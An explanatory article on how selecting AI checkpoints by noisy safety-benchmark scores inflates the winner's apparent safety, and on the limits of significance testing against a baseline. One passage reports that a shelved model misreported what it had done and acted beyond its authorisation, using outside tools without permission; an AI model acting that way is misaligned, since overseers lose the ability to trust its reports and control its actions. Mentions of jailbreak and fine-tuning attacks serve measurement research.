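# The winner's curse in choosing AI models by safety-benchmark scores, and whether a significance test against a baseline prevents it

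## How a checkpoint is scored for safety and called safer than a baseline

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best performer in a noisy comparison to look better than it is. In AI development, it arises when a company produces many versions of a model, scores each on a safety test of limited size, and keeps the version with the best score. Some of that version's lead may reflect real safety and some of it is luck, but no one can tell from the score alone how much is due to each. A natural safeguard is to require that the chosen version also beat the model already in use by a margin that luck would rarely produce.

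Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints and one baseline. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and here it means any version the team could release. The baseline is the model that the new one would replace. The team runs all 21 through the same safety benchmark and wants to release the checkpoint that looks safest. Somebody will eventually have to describe that checkpoint to a release committee or the public, and will probably write that it is safer than the old model.

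### From prompts to a harm rate

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts, many of them requests that a model should refuse or handle with care. The team sends each prompt to the model and gives the response to a judge, which can be a person but is often another AI model following a written policy. The judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The harm rate is the share of responses judged unsafe, so a lower rate is safer.

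Developers often publish the share of responses that are safe, rather than the harm rate, in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its test results. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that stay within the company's safety policies. A safe completion rate of 93% is a harm rate of 7%.

A model's harm rate depends on the test used to measure it. OpenAI built its main set of prompts from difficult conversations with real users, focusing on cases its existing models did not yet handle well, because models were close to the maximum score on the earlier tests. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also ran the tests with the product's outer safeguards switched off, so the scores describe the model alone. It advises against comparing scores across system cards, since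 policies, judges and prompts change from one to the next. To compare a checkpoint with a baseline, a team therefore has to rerun the baseline on the same prompts with the same judge. Even then, the baseline's score can change a little, because OpenAI's figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it first launched.

Some safety tests are more complicated. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every one of a set number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied more on automated searches for inputs that would make the model misbehave than on fixed lists of prompts. The effects of selection are easiest to work out in the simplest case, a fixed list with one verdict per prompt.

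### Where the candidates come from

Training a model takes many steps, and developers save copies along the way. They may repeat a training run with another random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training data. They may also change the mix of data or give the finished model different standing instructions. Five data mixes, two seeds and two saved copies per run already make 20 candidates.

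Versions of one model can differ a good deal in safety. Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4 occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, under certain instructions, and that several rounds of further training largely resolved such problems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluating models during training and deployment and using the results to plan training, launch and mitigation. Developers who use test results to guide training are already selecting among candidates, even if they never compare them formally.

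It is harder to determine how developers make the final choice. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training, some with broad safety training and some without it, and then the final release candidate. Its stated purpose was to track how dangerous capabilities developed, rather than to rank snapshots by harm rate and release the one with the lowest. The example of choosing among 20 checkpoints is therefore an idealisation. Real teams also weigh capability and cost, and they run many safety tests at once.

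### What chance does to a score

Suppose that the benchmark has 400 prompts and that the baseline and all 20 candidates have a true harm rate of 10%, which is the rate that unlimited testing on prompts of the same kind would show. No candidate is safer than the baseline, but the team does not know this because it has only the 21 scores. The example deliberately includes no real improvement, so every improvement in the scores is an error, and such errors are easy to count.

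To turn verdicts into a score, write 1 for each unsafe response and 0 for each safe one, and take the average. Statisticians call this the sample mean, and here it is simply the measured harm rate: 37 unsafe responses out of 400 give 9.25%. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the true rate. For a true rate p and n independent prompts,

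standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. Counted in prompts, each candidate should give 40 unsafe responses, plus or minus about 6. Roughly 95% of the time, a model truly at 10% will score somewhere between 7% and 13%. Longer tests help slowly: 1,600 prompts, four times as many, only halve the standard error. The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated to one another, and clusters of similar prompts or an unreliable judge can make the real error larger.

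Now take one checkpoint that the team singled out before any testing, and suppose that it gives 28 unsafe responses, a measured harm rate of 7%. Its measured gain, the baseline's harm rate minus its own, is 3 points. Could luck account for that? A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the checkpoint is no safer than the baseline. The analyst then works out how often a model truly at 10% would score 7% or lower. That probability is the p-value, and here it is about 2.3%. (This treats the baseline's 10% as known. In practice the baseline's score comes from the same 400 prompts and has an error of its own.)

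In the example, none of the candidates is better than the baseline, so the probability that the checkpoint is no better than the baseline is 100%, whatever the p-value is. The p-value is easy to mistake for that probability.

The significance level is the threshold that the team sets in advance, most often 5%. If the p-value falls below it, the team rejects the null hypothesis and calls the gain statistically significant. With 400 prompts and a baseline known to have an unsafe-response rate of 10%, a checkpoint passes at the 5% level if it gives 29 unsafe responses or fewer. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass 3.6% of the time. If the limit were 30, it would pass 5.2% of the time, slightly more than the 5% allowed.

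A checkpoint that really is safer can also fail the test. Power is the chance that a checkpoint with a real gain of a given size passes. Under the 29-response rule, a checkpoint with a true unsafe-response rate of 7% passes a little over 60% of the time. A checkpoint with a true rate of 8%, a fifth lower than the baseline's, passes only about a third of the time.

A test with low power can also miss a real decline in safety. In its tests with image inputs, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored worse on hateful content than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that the regression "is not statistically significant". Luck could plausibly account for the drop, but the newer model may still be somewhat worse.

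### Three claims about one checkpoint

Suppose next that the checkpoint with 28 unsafe responses was not singled out beforehand but simply had the best score of the 20. That makes it the winner, and the team might say any of these things about it:

- It is the safest of the candidates.
- It is safer than the baseline.
- Its harm rate is 7%.

Each of these three claims can be true while another is false, though people often treat them as one claim stated at three levels of detail.

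The claim "It is the safest of the candidates" compares the 20 checkpoints only with one another, so it can be true even if all of them are less safe than the baseline. A team that has to ship one of the 20 may need only this claim, since the best score is still a reasonable guide to which one to pick.

A candidate is safer than the baseline if its true gain is above zero, even if the team has overlooked a safer candidate. A significance gate addresses this claim. Under such a gate, the team accepts a candidate only if a statistical test finds it better than the baseline at a set error level. Comparisons with an earlier model also matter outside the company. For instance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has provisions for models "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

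"Its harm rate is 7%" is a claim about size, and it can be wrong even when the checkpoint is safer than the baseline. If the winning checkpoint's true rate is 9% and the baseline's is 10%, the winner is safer, but anyone who relied on the 7% would expect 28 unsafe responses in the next 400 prompts and get about 36. For a checkpoint fixed in advance, researchers usually express the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time. With 28 unsafe responses out of 400, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 9.5%.

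OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains all three kinds of statement. OpenAI ranks its released models, though not the candidates, when it calls Astra its most robust model so far against prompt injection (malicious instructions that an attacker plants, for example, in a web page the model reads). It compares Astra with a baseline when it says that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. It estimates the size of an improvement when it reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the harm rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. A test that supports one of these statements may provide little support for the others.

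### Releases that safety tests decided

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of its safety results. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had improved in other respects, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

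That account involves two standards. One compares the new model with the old one, and the new model did worse. The other is a minimum level that a model has to reach regardless of how its predecessor did. The winner's curse is less of a worry when the verdict is negative, because selection by score makes the chosen model look safer than it is. If OpenAI had picked this version partly for its safety scores, it failed even with inflated scores.

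A safety test changed what OpenAI released as the next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, received early access to the model on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the product's biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task, and it released the model on 17 November. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A change from rare refusals to complete refusal is hard to attribute to chance. But the task that exposed the weakness also supplied the evidence of the fix, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence about other kinds of requests than it would be if the task had not helped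 prompt the change.

A developer can also release a model that has not improved on every safety test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the model's results on the standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still released it, alongside assessments of several other kinds of risk. A rule requiring a significant improvement on every safety test would have prevented the release.

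Suppose the team with 20 equal candidates picks the one with the best score, tests it against the baseline and gets a p-value below 5%. If the team announces that this candidate is safer than the baseline when its true gain is zero or negative, it has made a false certification. Does requiring a significant margin keep false certifications as rare as the 5% suggests? And when a winner does pass, can its measured gain be trusted? Most of the direct evidence comes from benchmarks for coding, classification and mathematics, so the answers for safety scores also depend on how well those results carry over.

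## Where the noise in a safety score comes from

The standard error of 1.5 points in the example with 400 prompts came from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n). It covers three kinds of luck: which prompts the test contains, which response the model gives, and whether the judge labels that response correctly. These vary from one prompt to the next, so they average out as the test gets longer. Other kinds of luck affect every prompt at once. A lenient judge, a weak attack or a lucky training run shifts the whole score, and using ten times as many prompts would not reduce that error.

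The table shows what reduces each source of error. The last column applies when a team averages the scores of several models it trained the same way.

| Source of error | More prompts | More responses per prompt | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the test contains | Yes | No | No |
| Random decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A judge's random changes of verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
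| Choice of judge | No | No | No |
| Randomness in the attack | If the attack restarts for each prompt | If the attack runs again each time | If the attack runs again each time |
| Strength of the attack | No | No | No |
| Training seed | No | No | Yes |

### Prompts and random decoding

A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. This is decoding, and a setting known as the temperature controls how random it is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the second. Write pᵢ for the chance that the model responds unsafely to prompt i. Part of the error in a harm rate arises because prompts differ in pᵢ and the test contains only some of them. The rest arises because the team sees one response to each prompt, rather than pᵢ itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance (the square of the standard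 error) for n independent prompts with K responses to each. For harm rates it becomes

variance = [Var(pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K] / n.

When K is 1, the two terms in the brackets add up to p(1 − p), which gives the simpler formula.

Suppose that 80% of the prompts never produce an unsafe response and the other 20% produce one in half of attempts. The harm rate is 10%, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.05/K. With 400 prompts and one response to each, the standard error is 1.5 points. Five responses to each prompt reduce it to 1.1, and unlimited responses would reduce it only to 1.0. If the team used the same 2,000 responses on 2,000 different prompts, the standard error would be 0.7. New prompts shrink both terms, so repeated responses make most sense when good prompts are scarce.

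*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same capability-test questions, mostly in coding and mathematics. At ordinary temperatures, randomness in decoding usually added more error to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of questions did. This may not hold for safety tests, because a well-trained model refuses many prompts every time.

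*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in tests of refusals by models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from several responses 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% when the model always chose the most likely word and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. These figures are for verdicts on individual prompts, and some of the errors cancel when the verdicts are combined into a harm rate.

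Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The total error with one answer per question stays the same, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The team would also be testing a setting that its users may never encounter.

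Another mistake is to run the same 400 prompts five times and report the spread of the five scores as the margin of error. That spread leaves out the variation that comes from which prompts the test happens to contain. Wang gives the example of two models that score 50 and 52 on the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change an answer. The spread between reruns would be zero for each model, yet a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order. The spread between reruns is enough only if the conclusion is limited to the prompts in the test.

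### Clustered prompts

Test writers often produce prompts in families, such as one harmful request in ten phrasings or one jailbreak template around ten requests. The verdicts within a family tend to agree, so the tenth phrasing adds little information. If the 400 prompts are 40 families of ten, and every prompt in a family gets the same verdict, the team effectively has 40 observations. The standard error is then 4.7 points rather than 1.5. If the correlation between verdicts in the same family is 0.3, the standard error is 2.9 points.

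Miller's correction adds a term to the usual squared standard error. For each pair of prompts in the same family, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score. It sums these products, counting each pair twice, and divides by n² to get the added term. When scores in a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the usual one for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. All three are capability tests, and the ratio for a safety test depends on how alike its prompts are.

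The correction treats the families as a sample from a larger pool. If a benchmark instead covers a fixed list of harm categories and the claim is only about those categories, prompts that share a category do not cause this problem, but prompts that share a template still can. Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family, so the team should first average them within each prompt rather than count 2,000 responses to 400 prompts as 2,000 observations.

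### When no response is unsafe

The usual formula breaks down when a model gets a perfect score. If p is 0, then p(1 − p) is also 0, and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on it for small tests. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the usual interval.)

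Suppose a model gives no unsafe response to 100 independent prompts. If its true harm rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after zero failures in n trials. For 400 prompts the limit is 0.75%, and a team that wants to rule out a harm rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

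Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when the failure rate is near zero. For zero failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. This is a little wider than the interval from the rule of three because it allows for error in both directions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, averaged over all possible success rates. It does much worse when failures are rare. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 prompts, and the usual interval would then be a single point at zero.

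The prompts also have to be independent. If the 100 prompts are ten phrasings of each of ten requests, and all ten phrasings of a request always get the same verdict, the upper limit is about 26%.

### The judge

An AI judge may give two different verdicts on the same response. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how often this happens on 29 tasks not specific to safety and calculates how many repeat verdicts a team should collect. The problem may be small in safety tests. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), three runs of a safety judge on identical responses varied very little for most models.

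The choice of judge adds far more noise than rerunning the same judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, collected 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judges score them repeatedly under several wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences in how they scored particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. Variation between repeated identical calls added less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

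Those percentages apply mainly to claims about the size of a model's harm rate, such as "its harm rate is 7%". When the same judge scores a candidate and the baseline, any strictness that shifts both scores equally does not affect the measured gain.

Some disagreement comes from responses that are hard to classify. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), five AI judges agreed with one another 89.1% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for human annotators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges also gave inconsistent verdicts when the same response was paraphrased or translated. Such errors average out over many unrelated prompts if they are as likely to raise the harm rate as to lower it.

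Even random mistakes by the judge can shift a low measured harm rate. If a judge mislabels 2% of safe responses and 2% of unsafe ones, a model with a true harm rate of 1% will have a measured rate of about 3%, however long the test is. This is because nearly all the responses are safe, so nearly all the mistakes are false alarms.

Judges can also err repeatedly in the same direction, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents with 6,442 human-labelled responses to attacks. The effect can be large. In *DACE* (2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues trained a model to resist an automated attacker, using one judge's verdicts as the training signal. That judge then found no unsafe responses to 337 adversarial prompts, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.9% on the harm rate. Two other judges put the same checkpoint's harm rate on those prompts at 3.0% and 17.8%.

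### The attack

Many safety tests add an attack that tries to push the model into an unsafe response. Testers choose the attack's strength, so it is not a random error, and it determines which harm rate the test measures. On the HarmBench benchmark, the model that Yu and colleagues trained had a harm rate of 12.2% on the plain requests. The rate rose to 17.8% under the automated attack PAIR and to 42.8% under another automated attack, AutoDAN-Turbo.

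Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, studied attackers who retrain an openly available model on harmful examples. With their defence, BECON, the harm rate was 1.0% after 5 passes through the examples, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Comparing a candidate's score with a baseline's is therefore of little use unless both models faced the same attack with the same amount of retraining.

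Attacks also add randomness. An automated attacker is often a language model itself, and a second run may find different weaknesses. If the attacker starts afresh on each prompt, a longer test averages over this variation. But if the team retrains the model once on harmful data and then asks it thousands of questions, the random variation from that retraining affects every answer, and only repeating the retraining would reveal it.

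Repeated attacks on one prompt are not independent trials, either. Yu and colleagues tried ten strategies on each of 158 harmful requests in multi-turn conversations. Overall, 37.5% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one strategy worked on 79.1% of the requests. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that second figure would have been about 99%, so some requests were evidently much harder to exploit than others.

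### The training seed

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets that excluded safety-related questions. For each pairing of model and dataset, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then measured the share of requests each checkpoint fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

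For Llama after four passes through one of the collections, the harm rate ranged from 73% to 82% across five seeds. All five models faced the same prompts, and the judge ran at temperature zero. If the models were equally safe, random decoding alone would produce an average spread of at most 4.6 points. But Fraser and colleagues singled out this case because it had the widest spread, so 9 points overstates the typical effect. They also found that fine-tuning made the models less safe in every combination, so seed noise did not hide that larger change.

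A ranking based on one seed can reverse when more seeds are run. Nguyen and colleagues first compared BECON with an earlier defence, RepNoise, on one seed. RepNoise did better under two of the attack settings, and they then reran those two with more seeds. Yu and colleagues similarly checked their training method, DACE, against an earlier one, MAGIC. The table gives the harm rates in per cent.

| Method and test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
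|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 20 passes of harmful training | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| BECON, 20 passes of harmful training | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| RepNoise, larger training steps | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| BECON, larger training steps | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| MAGIC, WildJailbreak | 19.8 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 1.6 |
| DACE, WildJailbreak | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

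On the first seed, with 20 passes, RepNoise led by almost 12 points. With 699 test questions, that lead was more than five standard errors, so it would have been highly significant in a test over the questions. But BECON led by 7 points on average over the three seeds. Three seeds are too few to show which method is better when one varies this much, and with the larger training steps the two scored almost the same. The first seed is also weak evidence for RepNoise, because Nguyen and colleagues chose these settings for RepNoise's good results on that seed. On the two new seeds, BECON did better in both settings.

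DACE's lead over MAGIC on WildJailbreak, a test with 2,000 adversarial prompts, is much less likely to reflect this kind of error. The gap of 12.8 points is about eight times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations, and the worst DACE run beat the best MAGIC run by more than 10 points. Across the same seeds, the difference between the methods on harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark was only noise. Their average compliance rates differed by 0.03 points, far less than either method varied between seeds.

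### Certifying a checkpoint or a training recipe

Whether seed noise matters depends on what the team wants to certify. If it plans to release one particular checkpoint, seed noise doesn't matter, because users will never interact with the models that other seeds would have produced. The team needs to know how this checkpoint would do on other prompts, and it can learn that from a single training run by testing on many prompts.

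If the team says that its new data mix produces safer models, or intends to train the next model the same way, it is making a claim about the training recipe, and each training run is one observation. If the harm rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a 400-prompt test adds a standard error of 1.5, one run estimates the recipe's average harm rate with a standard error of 4.3 points. Using four times as many prompts reduces that only to 4.1, while averaging four training runs reduces it to 2.5 or less.

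Significance tests over prompts can mislead a team that takes a difference between two checkpoints as a difference between their training recipes. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found, on one question-answering test, more significant differences than chance would produce between equally good models. Those differences can be real even though the checkpoints came from the same recipe.

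If a team is choosing among 20 checkpoints and a lucky training seed made one of them safer, the team keeps that gain by releasing that checkpoint. But any part of the checkpoint's lead that came from lucky prompts, responses or verdicts will probably disappear on the next test.

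## Why the best score among many candidates is too good

We can calculate how much of a winner's lead to attribute to luck. The calculation is simplest for the 20 candidates in the running example, which all have a true harm rate of 10%. We assume for now that each candidate is tested on its own set of 400 prompts, so the candidates' errors are independent.

### Twenty equal candidates

Each measured harm rate is the true rate plus an error, and the standard error is 1.5 points. For any one candidate, the errors would average zero over many tests. But the team keeps the candidate with the lowest score, and since the true rates are all equal, that is the one with the most negative error.

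To see how lucky it is likely to be, treat the errors as draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A single candidate's luck stays below 1.82 standard errors 96.6% of the time. The chance that all 20 stay below that mark is 0.966²⁰, or 50%. So half the time, at least one candidate looks better than it is by more than 1.82 standard errors. The average for the luckiest of 20 is slightly higher, at 1.87. Write c for this average, the expected maximum of K normal draws. Then

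expected lead of the winner = c × standard error = 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points.

The winner therefore shows a harm rate of about 7.2% on average when its true rate is 10%. An exact calculation with 400 yes-or-no verdicts gives 7.3%. The checkpoint with 28 unsafe responses looked 3 points safer than the baseline, which is roughly the average gap for the best of 20 candidates when none of them has improved.

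The baseline's score has an error too. If the team did not choose the baseline for its score, that error is as likely to shrink the winner's measured gain as to enlarge it, so the gain is still overstated by 2.8 points on average.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the effect in bidding for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates a tract's value tends to win it. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens without rival bidders. Anyone who ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

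### When the candidates really differ

Real checkpoints differ in safety. If one is much safer than the rest, it will almost always score best, and its score will be nearly unbiased. For three options, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, report an average disappointment of 0.85 standard errors when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove more generally that real differences can only reduce the bias. The team should therefore expect a bias of at most 2.8 points from 20 candidates with this standard error.

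Now suppose the true harm rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores also contain errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 points. The best of 20 scores should be 1.87 × 1.8 = 3.4 points better than average, which is a measured harm rate of 6.6%.

How much of that lead is real? For any candidate, write T for its true lead over the average candidate and E for the error in its favour, so that its measured lead is M = T + E. The best straight-line prediction of T from M multiplies M by the covariance of T and M, divided by the variance of M. Since the error has nothing to do with the true lead, the covariance is simply the variance of T. The multiplier is the shrinkage factor:

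shrinkage factor = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = 1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31.

On average, then, 31% of a measured lead is real. This also holds for the winner if true rates and errors both follow bell curves. The team chose the winner by measured lead alone, so once we know the size of that lead, we learn nothing more about the winner's true lead from the fact that its measured lead was the largest.

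The winner's true lead is therefore 0.31 × 3.4, or about 1 point. It scored 6.6%, but its true rate is about 9%. Choosing it was still sensible, because a candidate picked at random would be at 10% on average. With unlimited testing, the team could have found the safest of the 20, which would be at about 8.1%. Choosing by the noisy test achieved a little over half of that possible improvement, but the winner's measured lead of 3.4 points is almost twice what was possible.

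Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked this factor on capability tests. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions. They then picked winners on small subsets of those questions and compared each winner's lead on the subset with its lead on the remaining questions. When the subset had 16 questions, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across subsets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites scored very badly, probably because these widen the overall spread without making the top candidates easier to tell apart.

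To apply the correction, a team has to estimate how much its candidates truly differ. It can subtract the error variance of 2.25 from the variance of the 20 scores, here about 3.25. But a variance estimated from 20 scores is typically off by about a third, so the difference could easily come out as 0 or 2 instead of 1, which would make the shrinkage factor 0 or 0.47.

Shrinkage can change the ranking only if some candidates were tested less than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes, half of which had estimates four times as noisy as the rest. The noisy half were no better on average, yet one of them had the top estimate 93% of the time. The same could happen to a team that tests some checkpoints on 100 prompts and others on 400. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 points and the shrinkage factor is 0.1. A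 checkpoint that scores 5% on 100 prompts therefore has an expected true rate of 9.5%, while one that scores 7% on 400 prompts has an expected true rate of 9.1% and is the better choice.

### More candidates and more prompts

The table gives the winner's expected score when every candidate has a true harm rate of 10% and the errors are independent.

| Candidates | Expected maximum of the normal draws | Winner's score, 400 prompts | Winner's score, 1,600 prompts |
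|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.2% | 8.1% |

The first few added candidates increase the bias the most. Going from one candidate to five adds 1.7 points, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 1 point, because very large errors are rare.

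Longer tests reduce the bias and the standard error by the same factor. Over 400 prompts, the luckiest of 20 candidates gives about 11 fewer unsafe responses than expected from its true harm rate. Over 1,600 prompts, it gives about 22 fewer. The shortfall doubles while the number of prompts quadruples, so the bias in the measured harm rate halves.

When the candidates really differ, more prompts also help the team find a safer one. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 point, using 1,600 prompts instead of 400 cuts the overstatement from 2.3 points to 0.8 and raises the winner's true lead from 1.0 to 1.5. Using the same 32,000 responses to test 80 candidates on 400 prompts each would be worse on both counts, because the winner's true lead would be about 1.3 points and its score would overstate that lead by 3.0. The team would also have to train 60 more candidates.

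### Candidates that share their luck

The analysis so far assumes that each candidate has its own prompts, but in practice a team runs all of them on the same ones. If those 400 prompts happen to be easy, all 20 scores come out low together, but only errors that differ between candidates can affect which one wins. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

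In the earlier example, 80% of prompts never produce an unsafe response and the other 20% do so half the time. If the same prompts are risky for all 20 candidates, the choice of test prompts shifts every candidate's score equally, and only random decoding separates the scores. The error from decoding is 1.1 points, compared with a total error of 1.5, so the expected bias falls from 2.8 points to 2.1.

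In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) ran one language model with eight combinations of prompting and decoding settings on MMLU-Pro, a broad capability exam. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best combination. When each got its own eight questions, the average excess was 18.9 points. Part of that gap arises because eight questions make a much shorter test, but the comparison still favours shared questions for a team with a limited supply of test prompts.

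Those figures compare the winner's score with the best candidate's true accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, distinguishes this from the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true value. The second gap matters more to a team about to release the winner. On MMLU-Pro it was 3.5 and 21.4 points, larger than the earlier figures because the winner was not always the best candidate.

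Candidates' scores can be very strongly correlated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, describes an experiment in which two small language models classified short texts, using 105 to 111 prompts per pool. Two methods of estimating the effective number of candidates both gave only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones for a whole pool. Prompts written by a language model were especially alike. The bias in the best score grew with the number of prompts compared and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of test items. It reached 8.8 points in one task with 100 prompts and 100 items.

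The preprint describes correlation as inflating the bias, but its effective counts of three or four independent draws imply that correlation reduces it. The expected maximum is about 0.9 standard errors above the mean for three or four independent draws, compared with 2.5 for 100. A correction that treated every prompt as independent also overshot by so much that it was worse than no correction. The effective counts are only a rough guide, though. With 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, so three or four independent draws would produce a bias of less than 6 points, well below the 8.8 points in the preprint.

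Checkpoints from a single training run probably resemble one another, which would make the winner's curse milder but also leave less to gain from choosing among them. Two checkpoints that get the same verdict on almost every prompt cannot differ much in their true harm rates.

### What leaderboards show

The broadest measurements of this bias come from public leaderboards, which rank models by capability. In *SOTA or Luck?* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks covering coding, customer service, instruction following and answer quality. Their corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench test with 50 tasks. Seven of the 14 corrections were larger than 1 point.

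On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. This reduction of 0.9 points is an average over the two tied places, and the estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points. The reduction matters for claims of progress because 7 of the 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The formula for equal and independent candidates would have predicted a bias of almost 5 points. The estimated bias is much smaller because most entries are well behind the leaders and different entries tend to fail on the same problems.

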